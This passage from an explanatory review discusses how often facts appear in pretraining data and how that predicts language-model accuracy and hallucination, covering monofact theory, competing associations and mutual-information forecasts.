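Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. For Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, they plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy against the logarithm of their size. The points lay close to a straight line, with an R-squared of 0.98. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people who had the text in front of them, or a strong system trained specifically for the task. Their introduction gives a lower figure of one quadrillion (10^15) as an example.

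Li's results suggest that such estimates are far too pessimistic. Li sorted questions into seven tiers of obscurity. On the second-hardest tier, accuracy among models with downloadable weights rose by only 7.7 points for every tenfold increase in size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest of them at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16.5%. At that rate, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to reach 67.4%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already scored that. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, which Li estimates from its overall score to be between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters.

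This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because Li put a question in that tier if Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer it and Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model with a trillion parameters, could not. The downloadable models would look better on a neutral sample. The tiers are also based on which models could answer each question rather than on document counts, so the comparison is only an indirect check on the BLOOM estimate. Obscure facts are still difficult. On the hardest tier, the best models scored about 22% to 28%, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

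An S-shaped curve probably fits better than a straight line. Li describes accuracy on each tier with a curve that is almost flat for small models, rises steeply for larger ones and then levels off. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar curve to the accuracy of academic references written by 16 models with up to 405 billion parameters. If the BLOOM models were still near the flat beginning of such a curve, a straight line through their scores would greatly overestimate the model size needed.

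Model size still seems to matter for facts. Among 100 downloadable models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that newer models did not score significantly higher on facts than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month, compared with about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning.

Models can also get more rare facts right without extra parameters. When DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned before answering, its score on the second-hardest tier rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that the strongest models store rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but have more trouble recalling the rare ones. Many of those models' failures on rare facts may therefore be failures of recall, which extra parameters might not fix.

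## Why should rarity in the data lead to errors?

Rarity leads to errors partly because of how models learn. If the training text mentions a fact only a few times, what the model gains from one mention can fade before the next. There is also a statistical limit, because even a model with a perfect memory can't learn a fact that the text never mentions. A model trained to imitate text will often guess at such a fact anyway.

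### Small gains that fade

During pretraining, a model processes text in batches, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make that text more probable. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured how these adjustments affect a model's knowledge of single facts. The researchers resumed the training of partly trained OLMo models and added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, to the training data. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased each time. Others appeared only once. They then tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct ending of sentences about these facts.

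The probability rose just after each encounter and then fell, quickly at first and then more slowly. A model lost about as much of its gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. When the next encounter came before the gain had disappeared, the new gain added to what remained. Chang and colleagues think a model starts to give the right answer once enough gains have accumulated.

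On this account, whether a model learns a fact depends on the gap between mentions of it. Suppose, for illustration, that a gain lasts for 10 billion tokens. In a corpus of one trillion tokens, a fact with 1,000 evenly spaced mentions comes up every billion tokens, so its gains accumulate. A fact with ten mentions comes up every 100 billion tokens, so each gain is lost before the next mention. Training for longer on the same mixture would not help, because the gap would stay the same. Chang and colleagues offer this threshold as a hypothesis extrapolated from the forgetting curves. They did not follow rare facts through a whole training run.

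Their seven-billion-parameter model gained more from each encounter with a fact than their one-billion-parameter model. But it gained no more per encounter after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion. More text apparently doesn't make a model learn facts faster, though it may help because more facts come up often enough for the model to learn them. Gains from exact copies also faded faster than gains from paraphrases, so a hundred copies of one article probably teach a model less than a hundred different articles.

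A language model can fail to learn a fact even after encountering it many times. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and varied their share of the mixture. When biographies made up 40% of the text, a model with 410 million parameters saw each one about 100 times and recalled 80% of the details. When they made up 20%, a model of the same design learned almost nothing, even after training long enough to see each biography about 200 times. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from about 3,000 appearances of each one.

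Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model lowers its loss most by storing whatever is most useful for predicting the whole mixture. Below a certain share of the mixture, storing biographies reduces the loss less than storing more patterns from the web text, so the model stores hardly any biographies. A larger model has more room, so the critical share is lower. It follows that deleting some of the biographies at random, so that the rest appear more often, can even increase the total number that a model learns, and the researchers confirmed this.

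These models were tiny and the biographies made up a far larger share of the training data than most real topics do, so the thresholds are of little use to a forecaster. But the experiment shows why a count that is enough for one model may not be enough for another. Lu and Zhang also found that the number of exposures needed rose when they added web text to their biographies. Counts can still rank facts within a single training run, because a fact with ten times the mentions also has ten times the share.

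### Why the errors are confident

Slow learning explains why a model lacks a fact, but not why it so readily gives a false answer. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) offers a clue from small models trained on invented biographies. The models first learned which answers were common overall, such as which cities many people come from. Their progress then stalled, for longer when there were more people to learn about, before they began to learn facts about individuals.

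During the stall, the models were developing the attention patterns that connect a person's name to the stored facts. (Attention is how a model selects which earlier words to use.) When the researchers gave a new model the patterns of one that had passed this stage, the stall disappeared. The stall was also shorter when the text mentioned some people much more often than others, perhaps because seeing those names often helped the model develop patterns that it could then use for everyone.

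As soon as the models learned facts about individuals, they also began making overconfident predictions about people who were not in their training data. A plausible explanation is that the mechanism for retrieving facts by name produces an answer even when the model has stored nothing about that person.

### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

A forecaster can estimate how often the facts missing from a corpus would come up, even without being able to list them all. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method, Good–Turing estimation, while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

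Suppose a collection contains ten documents, each giving one person's birthday. Four give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and the other four each give the birthday of a different, little-known person. To estimate the chance that an eleventh document will give the birthday of someone not yet in the collection, the Good–Turing method divides the number of people who appear exactly once by the number of documents. Here that is 4/10, or 40%.

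We can see why by removing each document in turn and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. They do if the document is about Einstein or Curie, but not if it is about one of the other four people. So in four cases out of ten, someone who had read only the other nine documents would not have come across the person in the removed one.

A monofact is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. Assuming one fact per document, the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the total number of documents, not by the number of distinct facts. In this example, the monofact rate is 40%, although four of the six people (67%) appear once.

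The difference can be much larger in a long-tailed corpus. In the earlier Zipf example of a million entities, half are mentioned exactly once (rounding fractions down), but those mentions make up less than 4% of the total.

### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that the monofact rate sets a minimum for hallucination under certain conditions. Leaving out terms that are small for large collections, their result is:

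hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the statements a model generates. If a calibrated model generates certain statements with a probability of one in a million each, their average probability in real text should also be one in a million. Miscalibration measures how far a model departs from this.

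In the birthday collection, about 40% of future documents would give birthdays that aren't in the first ten. A calibrated model must devote about 40% of its output to birthdays that weren't in its training data. Nothing in that data shows which of these are true, and each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones (ignoring leap years), so nearly all of these statements will be false. A model could avoid the errors by repeating only birthdays from its training data, but it would then be miscalibrated, because it would give no probability to new ones.

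The original result concerned text that a model generates without a prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to questions and to answers such as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compared writing an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid, using a test set of half valid answers and half random errors. They proved that a model's error rate in writing answers is at least about twice its error rate in judging them. If the corpus never mentions a person's birthday, the model can only guess whether a given date is right, so half of its judgments are wrong. It must therefore be wrong nearly every time it writes such a birthday.

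Their main example is a corpus in which 20% of birthday facts are monofacts, which appear exactly once. They expect a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training, to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. If the corpus states birthdays 100 million times, 20 million of those statements are monofacts. If questions about birthdays come from the same distribution as the corpus's statements, about 20% of them will concern someone whose birthday is missing from the corpus. The model has a one in 365 chance of guessing each of these correctly, so it will get about 20% × 364/365, or 19.95%, of all questions wrong. A model with a perfect memory would correctly answer the other 80%, which concern birthdays in the corpus.

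The exact guarantee is somewhat weaker. With 99% confidence,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the monofact rate, *E* is the number of wrong answers to each question, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ is miscalibration. With *s* at 20%, *E* at 364 and no miscalibration, 100 million examples guarantee an error rate of at least 18%. One million examples guarantee only about 8%, because the term that allows for chance is still large.

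Kalai and colleagues showed that their minimum is nearly the best possible by describing a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in the corpus, including those that appear once, and guesses the rest. All its errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw. The number of monofacts only indicates how many such people there are, so the example doesn't predict that a model will get the monofacts themselves wrong.

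So the theorem can't identify which questions a model will get wrong, and it doesn't explain why Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy keeps rising between ten mentions and ten thousand. A better explanation is that small gains accumulate and fade, and that the model has limited capacity. Kalai and Vempala note that models often invented academic references, although few references should be monofacts because most papers are listed in several places online. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

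### When the theorem applies

The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that no pattern in the data would help a model infer them. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but nationalities may not, because people's names often give a clue. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) studied cases where such patterns do exist. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and DNA changes that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. They varied the monofact rate of the training sets and counted how many correct answers the models found in test data newer than the models' knowledge.

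Higher monofact rates consistently led to more correct discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that a calibrated model trained on many monofacts will propose more things it has not seen. If half of the plausible candidates are true, these proposals should include one discovery for every false statement. *Innovation* (2026) similarly derives a minimum hallucination rate from how much a model generates beyond its data, because with high probability a fixed fraction of that new material must be false. A high monofact rate is therefore best read as a prediction that a model will guess a lot, while the number of false guesses depends on the subject.

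Calibration is a reasonable assumption for base models. If a model could lower its loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, training would tend to make that change. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found base models well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, not only about the next token, on four sets of questions. Its definition of calibration differs from the theorem's, so this supports the assumption only indirectly. Post-training can weaken calibration. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which both Kalai papers reproduce, show good calibration on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterward.

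The model must also answer for rarity to cause errors. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and declines all others. A calibrated base model guesses because it declines only as often as its training text does. The theorem sets no minimum error rate for a model that post-training has taught to abstain more often, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. How often current products guess or abstain has to be measured separately.

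Finally, the 20% applies only if users' questions follow the same distribution as the corpus. In the Zipf example, if users asked about all million entities equally often, half of their questions would be about entities mentioned only once, although the monofact rate is below 4%. The theorem's minimum could then be far too low.

### Tests of the prediction

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction on data whose monofact rate they controlled. They began with bigram models, which generate each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items, such as an actor, a film and its director. A bigram model can produce a false list by joining the start of one true list to the end of another that shares an item with it.

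They trained these models on samples of 10,000 facts and had each generate 10,000 new lists. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false lists rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration rose too and the theorem subtracts it. But a forecast based on the monofact rate alone would have predicted about twice as many errors as the models made. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relation varied considerably with model type, capacity and data, so they draw only qualitative conclusions.

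They then fine-tuned (further trained) four existing transformers on invented biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Hallucinations were again less frequent at lower monofact rates. To test the role of calibration, they kept the monofact rate at about 28% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. This made one model, T5-Small, overconfident about the repeated examples, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, but early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

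These experiments support the direction of the prediction in small models with simple, invented or tabulated facts. They don't show that someone could calculate a large model's error rate from the monofact rate of a web corpus. Measuring the monofact rate would require counting paraphrases as the same fact, but the search tools available for trillion-token corpora count only names and strings.

### What a count leaves out

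Models need fewer exposures to learn some facts than others. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on 800 medical terms and their code numbers. Each pair appeared once in every pass through the data. The model needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn the pairs of which it already had some latent knowledge, and 11.4 to learn the others.

Earlier exposure to an entity also seems to affect how well a model learns new facts about it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that when models were trained further on updated information, the best predictor of whether they learned an update was how often the original corpus had mentioned the entity. Gains for rare entities were small and brief, and even those for common entities tended to fade as training continued. A model may therefore learn less from a few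 added documents about a rarely mentioned subject than from the same number about a popular one.

Text can also bring two names together without teaching a model how they are related. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as the name of a country's capital. One version of the text stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings. The other made the model work it out. A passage might give three cities different colours and then give the colour of the country's capital, so that all three cities appeared alongside the country equally often. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

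| Task | Trained on direct statements | Trained on indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Choose from several options | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Answer the question in reverse | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Use the fact in common-sense reasoning | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Combine two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Models trained on the direct statements learned that the names go together but little more. They gave the capital's name almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the same words without "not". Yet they correctly answered every simple question, the kind most studies of frequency use. A high co-occurrence count may therefore predict success on those questions but be a poor guide to whether a model can reason with the fact. The experiment used fine-tuning and only 20 pairs of facts, so the contrast may be weaker in pretraining, where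 common facts appear in many more contexts.

A count of correct statements also leaves out the false ones that compete with them. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give each solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to the correct solution and all possible wrong ones. Smaller models did not favor the correct solution. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, models of every size failed to favor the correct solution.

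A possible explanation is that training acts like data compression. A model can store a consistent rule compactly, whether the rule is true or false, but it has to memorise random errors one by one. Krestnikov designed two experiments to confirm this explanation, and neither did. The correct solution's advantage is also much smaller than it appears on a more common measure, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one. The same model chose correctly 87% of the time on that measure. The measure overstates the advantage because, if there are ten possible errors, even a model with no preference for truth will spread its probability among them, so the correct solution will beat any one of them.

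The result may not extend to birthdays and other arbitrary facts, which, unlike correct mathematics, don't follow rules that a model can learn. Still, it suggests that scattered mistakes in a corpus do less harm than the same number of mistakes that agree with one another. Counting the correct statements would not reveal this difference.

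## Can frequent mention also lead a model astray?

Frequent mention can lead a model astray when the training text connects part of a question more strongly with a wrong answer than with the right one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that describes an influential physicist who did not come up with special relativity, and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The detail about relativity rules out Einstein, but a model may still choose him because so much text connects him with relativity. The corpus contains plenty of text about both men, so this error doesn't come from a shortage of text, unlike errors about monofacts or facts missing from the corpus. The risk of an error therefore depends partly on how often the corpus supports the right answer compared with its strongest competitor.

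### How a common association can win

Hu and colleagues describe this competition with a simple mathematical model. Each cue in a prompt, which they call a key, suggests a task, meaning a particular way of answering. For example, many language models recommend walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but "car wash" suggests driving, because the car has to be there.

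Each pair of a key and a task has a prior weight, which depends only on counts from the training text:

prior weight = (this key's share of all keys) × (share of this key's appearances that go with this task)

For example, suppose short distances make up 1% of all the keys in a corpus, and 60% of their appearances concern the choice between walking and driving. That pair then has a prior weight of 0.6%. If car washes make up 0.05% of the keys, and 80% of their appearances involve bringing a car, the correct pair has a weight of 0.04%. The misleading pair, which Hu and colleagues call a shortcut, has 15 times the weight of the correct one.

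Hu and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which the wrong answer is at least about 15 times as probable as the right one in such a case. One condition is that the shortcut leads to its answer at least as reliably as the correct pair leads to the right answer. Another is that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two pairs. The result depends heavily on this second assumption, which means that the model ignores the evidence that should settle the question. They think the assumption fits best when the two keys rarely appear together in the training text, so the model has had little chance to learn which one matters.

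A more general version lets the prompt shift the balance by a limited factor. If the evidence in the prompt favoured the correct pair tenfold, the wrong answer would still be ahead by 1.5 to 1, but if it did so thirtyfold, the right answer would be ahead by 2 to 1. This calculation shows how an imbalance in the counts could produce errors, but not how often it does.

### Errors about facts that models know

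To look for such errors, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions that each describe two similar scientists and end with a detail that rules one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the choices are Einstein and Edward Witten. When the prompt contained only the two names and the description, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the prompt also included profiles of both scientists, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%. Without the profiles, the models often failed to recall or use facts that they could compare when the prompt supplied them.

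The researchers also asked separate yes-or-no questions about the deciding detail, such as whether Einstein won the prize and whether Witten did. GPT-5.2, on its high reasoning setting, answered both correctly for 87% of the pairs, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 6.3% of those cases. These mistakes made up 53% of its errors. Some may still reflect ignorance, because a model that guessed would get both yes-or-no questions right a quarter of the time.

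Models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, although a forecaster might expect more. Hu and colleagues measured fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. GPT-5.2's error rate was 8.2% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% otherwise, and every other model showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the shortcut is an association with a particular award, role or field, not a general preference for famous names.

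Another likely reason is that models have learned more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out. The yes-or-no questions support this explanation. Models that answered only one of the two correctly chose the wrong scientist more often when their mistake was about the wrong candidate than when it was about the right one. Hu and colleagues could not count the associations directly, because the models' developers don't publish their training data. The results show that models can fail to use facts they have learned, but they don't show that unequal counts are the reason.

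### Changing the frequencies

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of frequency by varying it. They invented 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. Some sentences connected the person with one of two institutions, here called B and F, and the rest stated a neutral fact. At the lowest "dose", each person appeared with each institution in two sentences. At the highest, one member of each pair appeared with F in 28 sentences and with B in two, and the counts were reversed for the other member.

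The researchers further trained three models of about three billion parameters on these sentences, using five doses and three random seeds. They then showed each model biographies of both people and asked which person matched a description. The description mentioned an institution that appeared in both biographies, so only the other details could identify the right person.

The models still leaned towards the person who had appeared more often with that institution in their training data. To measure this, Tong and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of the wrong name with that of the right name. The table shows how much the difference between the two changed when the description mentioned B, the wrong person's usual institution at high doses, instead of F.

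| Model | Effect at lowest dose | Effect at highest dose | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.013 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The slope, which is the increase from the lowest dose to the highest along a best-fitting line, was positive for all nine combinations of model and seed. This is good evidence that relative frequency can cause a preference. But the average slope was ten times as large for Ministral as for Llama. At the highest dose, mentioning B instead of F multiplied the ratio of the wrong name's per-token probability to the right name's by about 1.76 in Ministral and 1.07 in Llama. A ratio of counts may therefore indicate the direction of a model's preference, but a forecaster would have to test the model to learn how strong the preference is.

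The experiment trained only the last four layers of each model, and only on text about these people, so the effects could be larger or smaller in pretraining. A change in preference may also leave the model's answer unchanged.

Tong and colleagues also looked for competing associations in Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the scientist questions. They selected 91 questions that the model had got wrong, each containing one phrase that favoured the right scientist and one that favoured the wrong scientist. The model then answered each question ten times, with some randomness, and chose the right scientist 37.9% of the time. Neutralising the misleading phrase raised this to 52.4%, while neutralising the helpful phrase lowered it to 15.4%. Neutralising an unrelated phrase of the same length as the misleading one left the rate almost unchanged from 37.9%, at 38.0%.

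Phrases about awards, education and similar details affected the model's preference about as much in questions it got right as in those it got wrong, so a strong association alone was not a sign of error. But pairs of phrases pulled the preference in opposite directions more often when the model was wrong (19.3% of pairs) than when it was right (13.7%). A forecaster who counts only one association would miss this conflict.

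### Choosing the country with more mentions

The OLMo 2 pretraining corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil is about 15 times larger. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that when models early in training are asked which of two countries is larger, they tend to choose the one mentioned more often.

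This shortcut partly works because texts tend to mention large countries more often. Across 215 countries and territories, the correlation between mentions and area is 0.62, with both on logarithmic scales. If the two followed a joint normal distribution, the more frequently mentioned of two random countries would be the larger one about 71% of the time. A model can use this shortcut without knowing any country's area, but it will wrongly choose France as larger than Brazil.

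Chan and colleagues tested whether the early models were using rough knowledge of size by also asking which country is smaller. A model with such knowledge should then choose the less frequently mentioned one. They studied nine kinds of comparison, including area, GDP and year of birth, and asked about each in both directions. At the first public snapshot of OLMo 2 32B, after nine billion tokens of training, mention counts were the most important predictor of its choices in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, so the model was favouring common names even where they were usually the wrong answer.

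To track changes during training, the researchers tried to predict each snapshot's choices from three things: which entity had appeared more often in the corpus so far, which came first in the question, and which had the larger true value. They then measured how much accuracy the predictions lost when each predictor was removed. Mention counts mattered most at first, but models soon switched to favouring the first or last name in the question. Some began to use the true values only later. For country areas, the 32-billion-parameter model reached this stage after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The two smaller models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, never reached it. Their mistakes depend mainly on the order of the names in the question, and corpus counts can't predict that order.

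The researchers also trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch to find out what causes the first stage. When they selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the preference for common names became much weaker. This selection also changed the topics of the text, which may have contributed to the result. Adding more solved comparisons did not weaken the preference, but it helped the models eventually learn the task. They failed when these examples made up 0.01% of the text and succeeded at 0.1%. Even late in training, the successful models were more accurate when the right answer was the country mentioned more often.

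### Popularity and conflicting accounts

Some questions ask about something close to frequency, such as popularity. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked two finished Olmo 3 models which of two entities was more popular, and used the answers to rank entities. They compared these rankings with how often each of 2,000 entities was mentioned in the models' 7.4 trillion tokens of training text. The average rank correlation was 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

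These correlations are high partly because the researchers chose only the most and least mentioned entities from a larger sample. Among the least mentioned, the larger model's correlation was 0.31, still higher than the 0.10 for Wikipedia page views. Finished models therefore seem to retain some information about how often even rare names appeared in their training data. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments reflect mentions more closely than popularity on Wikipedia. Their figures don't fully support this, because the study compared both judgments and page views with mentions, but didn't compare judgments with page views. It also measured only judgments of popularity, not factual errors.

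A corpus can also contain competing answers to the same question. Some web pages say that Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910, and others say 27 August. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 such questions, checked that authoritative sources supported each account, and tested whether 32 models could give all the accounts from memory. The best model, Kimi K3, did so for 52.4% of the questions, gave only some of the accounts for 45.3%, and failed on the remaining 2.4%.

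Pan and colleagues counted the documents in a public web corpus that supported each account. Models gave incomplete answers more often when one account had many more documents than the other. In a regression that included both counts, a one-standard-deviation increase in the majority account's count was associated with 10.2 percentage points fewer failed answers but 14.2 points more incomplete ones. The same increase in the minority account's count was associated with 15.1 points more complete answers.

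The researchers plausibly infer that models usually recall the majority account, but their figures show only how often models left out an account, not which one. The counts also come from a proxy corpus, and an incomplete answer may still be true, because the majority account may well be correct. Even so, to predict whether a model will mention a disagreement, a forecaster should count the documents that give the less common account.

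### Is frequency really the cause?

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found evidence against a simple version of the frequency explanation. They gave eight models questions from PopQA and studied the final step, in which a model converts its internal state into a score for every possible next token. The average internal state across all the questions favoured the wrong token over the right one in 67% to 82% of failures. The token scores it produced also correlated with how common the tokens are, at about 0.5 to 0.57. Common words therefore seemed to be crowding out the right answers.

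If a preference for common words causes the errors, removing that preference should fix many of them. Ruscio and Thompson identified a direction in the models' internal state that is associated with token frequency, and removed it. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made the correct first token the most likely one in only 2.5% of failures, compared with 0.8% for a random change of the same size. Across the eight models, the figure ranged from 1.7% to 5.4%. In five newer Qwen3 models, it was about 1%, no better than the random change.

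Strengthening the right answer worked much better. When the researchers raised its support to a level typical of the model's correct answers, the right first token won in 83% to 92% of failures in the original eight models. This isn't a practical remedy, because it requires knowing the answer, and most of the full answers were still wrong. The result also doesn't explain why the support was low, though weak learning of rare facts is one possibility.

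The experiment shows that a correlation with frequency need not mean that frequency is the cause. But it tested the frequency of single tokens, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. Removing a general preference for common tokens would not remove a specific association, such as the one between relativity and Einstein. The result is therefore strong evidence that a preference for common words does not cause most errors, but only weak evidence against competition between associations as a cause.

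Some failures seem to have little to do with frequency of any kind. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found between 18 and 45 questions that it answered correctly in one prompt format and got wrong in another. The facts and their counts were the same in both formats.

### Counting the competitor

A forecaster should count how often the subject of a question appears in the training data with the right answer, and how often it appears with the wrong answer of the same type that accompanies it most often. For Dante's birthplace, these answers might be Florence and Ravenna. Suppose two lesser-known poets each appear with their birthplace in 100 documents. If no other city appears with the first poet in more than ten documents, but another city appears with the second in 1,000, a model is probably more likely to get the second poet's birthplace wrong, even though the usual co-occurrence count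 is the same for both.

Predicting errors requires both counts, not just their ratio. An answer that appears in five documents and a competitor that appears in one have the same ratio as an answer that appears in 5,000 and a competitor that appears in 1,000, but a model is much less likely to have learned the first fact. None of these researchers tested the two counts together as a predictor of errors on a real pretraining corpus, so we don't yet know how much the competitor's count adds.

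The strongest competitor is easy to find when a question comes with a list of options, as in the medical exam questions for which Jia and colleagues compared the counts of several diseases. For an open question, the forecaster needs a list of plausible answers, such as all large cities, and a count for each. A company can use these counts even if it doesn't know the right answers to its users' questions, because a question is risky if the two leading candidates have similar counts, whichever of them is right.

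Where possible, the count should also be limited to documents about the relation in question. Documents about Dante's death in Ravenna make Ravenna a likelier answer for his birthplace, Florence, only if the model confuses his death with his birth. Very common names cause a similar problem, since Paris will appear alongside almost any poet. Mutual information can reduce that problem by adjusting a co-occurrence count for how common each name is.

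## How accurate are the forecasts, for groups of questions and for single answers?

Counts from training data can forecast a model's average accuracy on a group of questions fairly well, but they are much worse at forecasting whether the model will answer a particular question correctly.

*Beyond Scaling* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt at a group-level forecast. It is the final version of the study that aimed to predict gaps in a model's knowledge before an expensive training run. The researchers tested 21 open models and three of their own, with between 14 million and 176 billion parameters, on 12,671 facts of 15 types, such as a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters location.

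A model may complete a fact correctly with one phrasing and incorrectly with another, so the researchers had GPT-4o write 20 phrasings, such as "was born in" and "life began in", for each type of fact. Each model completed each phrasing of a fact 20 times, with some randomness, and a completion counted as correct if it contained the answer. A model's accuracy on a fact is the share of these 400 completions that were correct.

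### From a count to a forecast

Jiang and colleagues compared three scores. The simplest is the co-occurrence count on a logarithmic scale:

co-occurrence score = log₂(number of documents that mention both entities)

This score uses the logarithm of the count, so it rises by one whenever the count doubles. For Pythia-12B, the logarithm has an R-squared of 0.602 with accuracy, compared with 0.000 for the raw count.

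The second score also considers how common each entity is on its own. The researchers argue that a model learns the location of NVIDIA's headquarters more easily than that of Apple's, because "Apple" appears in so many unrelated contexts. They call this property specificity and combine it with frequency:

*I* = *P*(*s*, *o*) × log₂[*P*(*s*, *o*) / (*P*(*s*) × *P*(*o*))]

Here *s* is the entity in the question and *o* is the answer. *P*(*s*) and *P*(*o*) are the shares of documents that mention each one, and *P*(*s*, *o*) is the share that mention both. The fraction in brackets compares how often the two appear together with how often they would by chance.

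Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus of a million mention a certain poet and 10,000 mention a certain city. If the two were unrelated, about ten documents would mention both. If 80 do, the fraction is 8 and its logarithm is 3, so *I* is 0.00008 × 3, or 0.00024.

Values of *I* are mostly tiny and very uneven, so the researchers take the logarithm again and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. They call the result MI, after mutual information, although it is only one part of mutual information as information theory defines it. In an earlier version of the paper, *SMI* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a logarithm of −30 becomes an MI of 0, and a logarithm of 0 becomes an MI of 1. The logarithm for the poet is about −12, which gives an MI of 0.6.

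The third score, Size-dependent Mutual Information (SMI), adds the model's number of parameters, Φ:

SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂ Φ)

MI is less than 1, so raising it to a power greater than 1 makes it smaller. The power gets closer to 1 as models grow, so a larger model has a higher SMI for the same fact. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the power is 1.03 and the poet's SMI is 0.59.

If two entities appear together no more often than they would by chance, *I* is zero or negative and has no logarithm. The researchers treated these rare cases as anomalies and left them out. This may remove some of the facts that a model is least likely to know, as may also have happened when Kandpal and colleagues dropped questions with a count of zero.

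### How well the scores fit

The researchers sorted the facts into narrow bins by score, averaged the accuracy in each bin, and fitted a straight line to the averages. R-squared measures how well this line fits. They also compared the line's forecast for each fact with the model's accuracy on that fact, squared the difference, and averaged the squares. The results for four of the models were:

| Model | R-squared, co-occurrence | R-squared, MI | R-squared, SMI | Squared error per fact, co-occurrence | Squared error per fact, SMI |
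|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.240 | 0.375 | 0.378 | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.524 | 0.701 | 0.705 | 0.074 | 0.070 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.602 | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.087 | 0.075 |
| BLOOM-176B | 0.644 | 0.764 | 0.766 | 0.073 | 0.060 |

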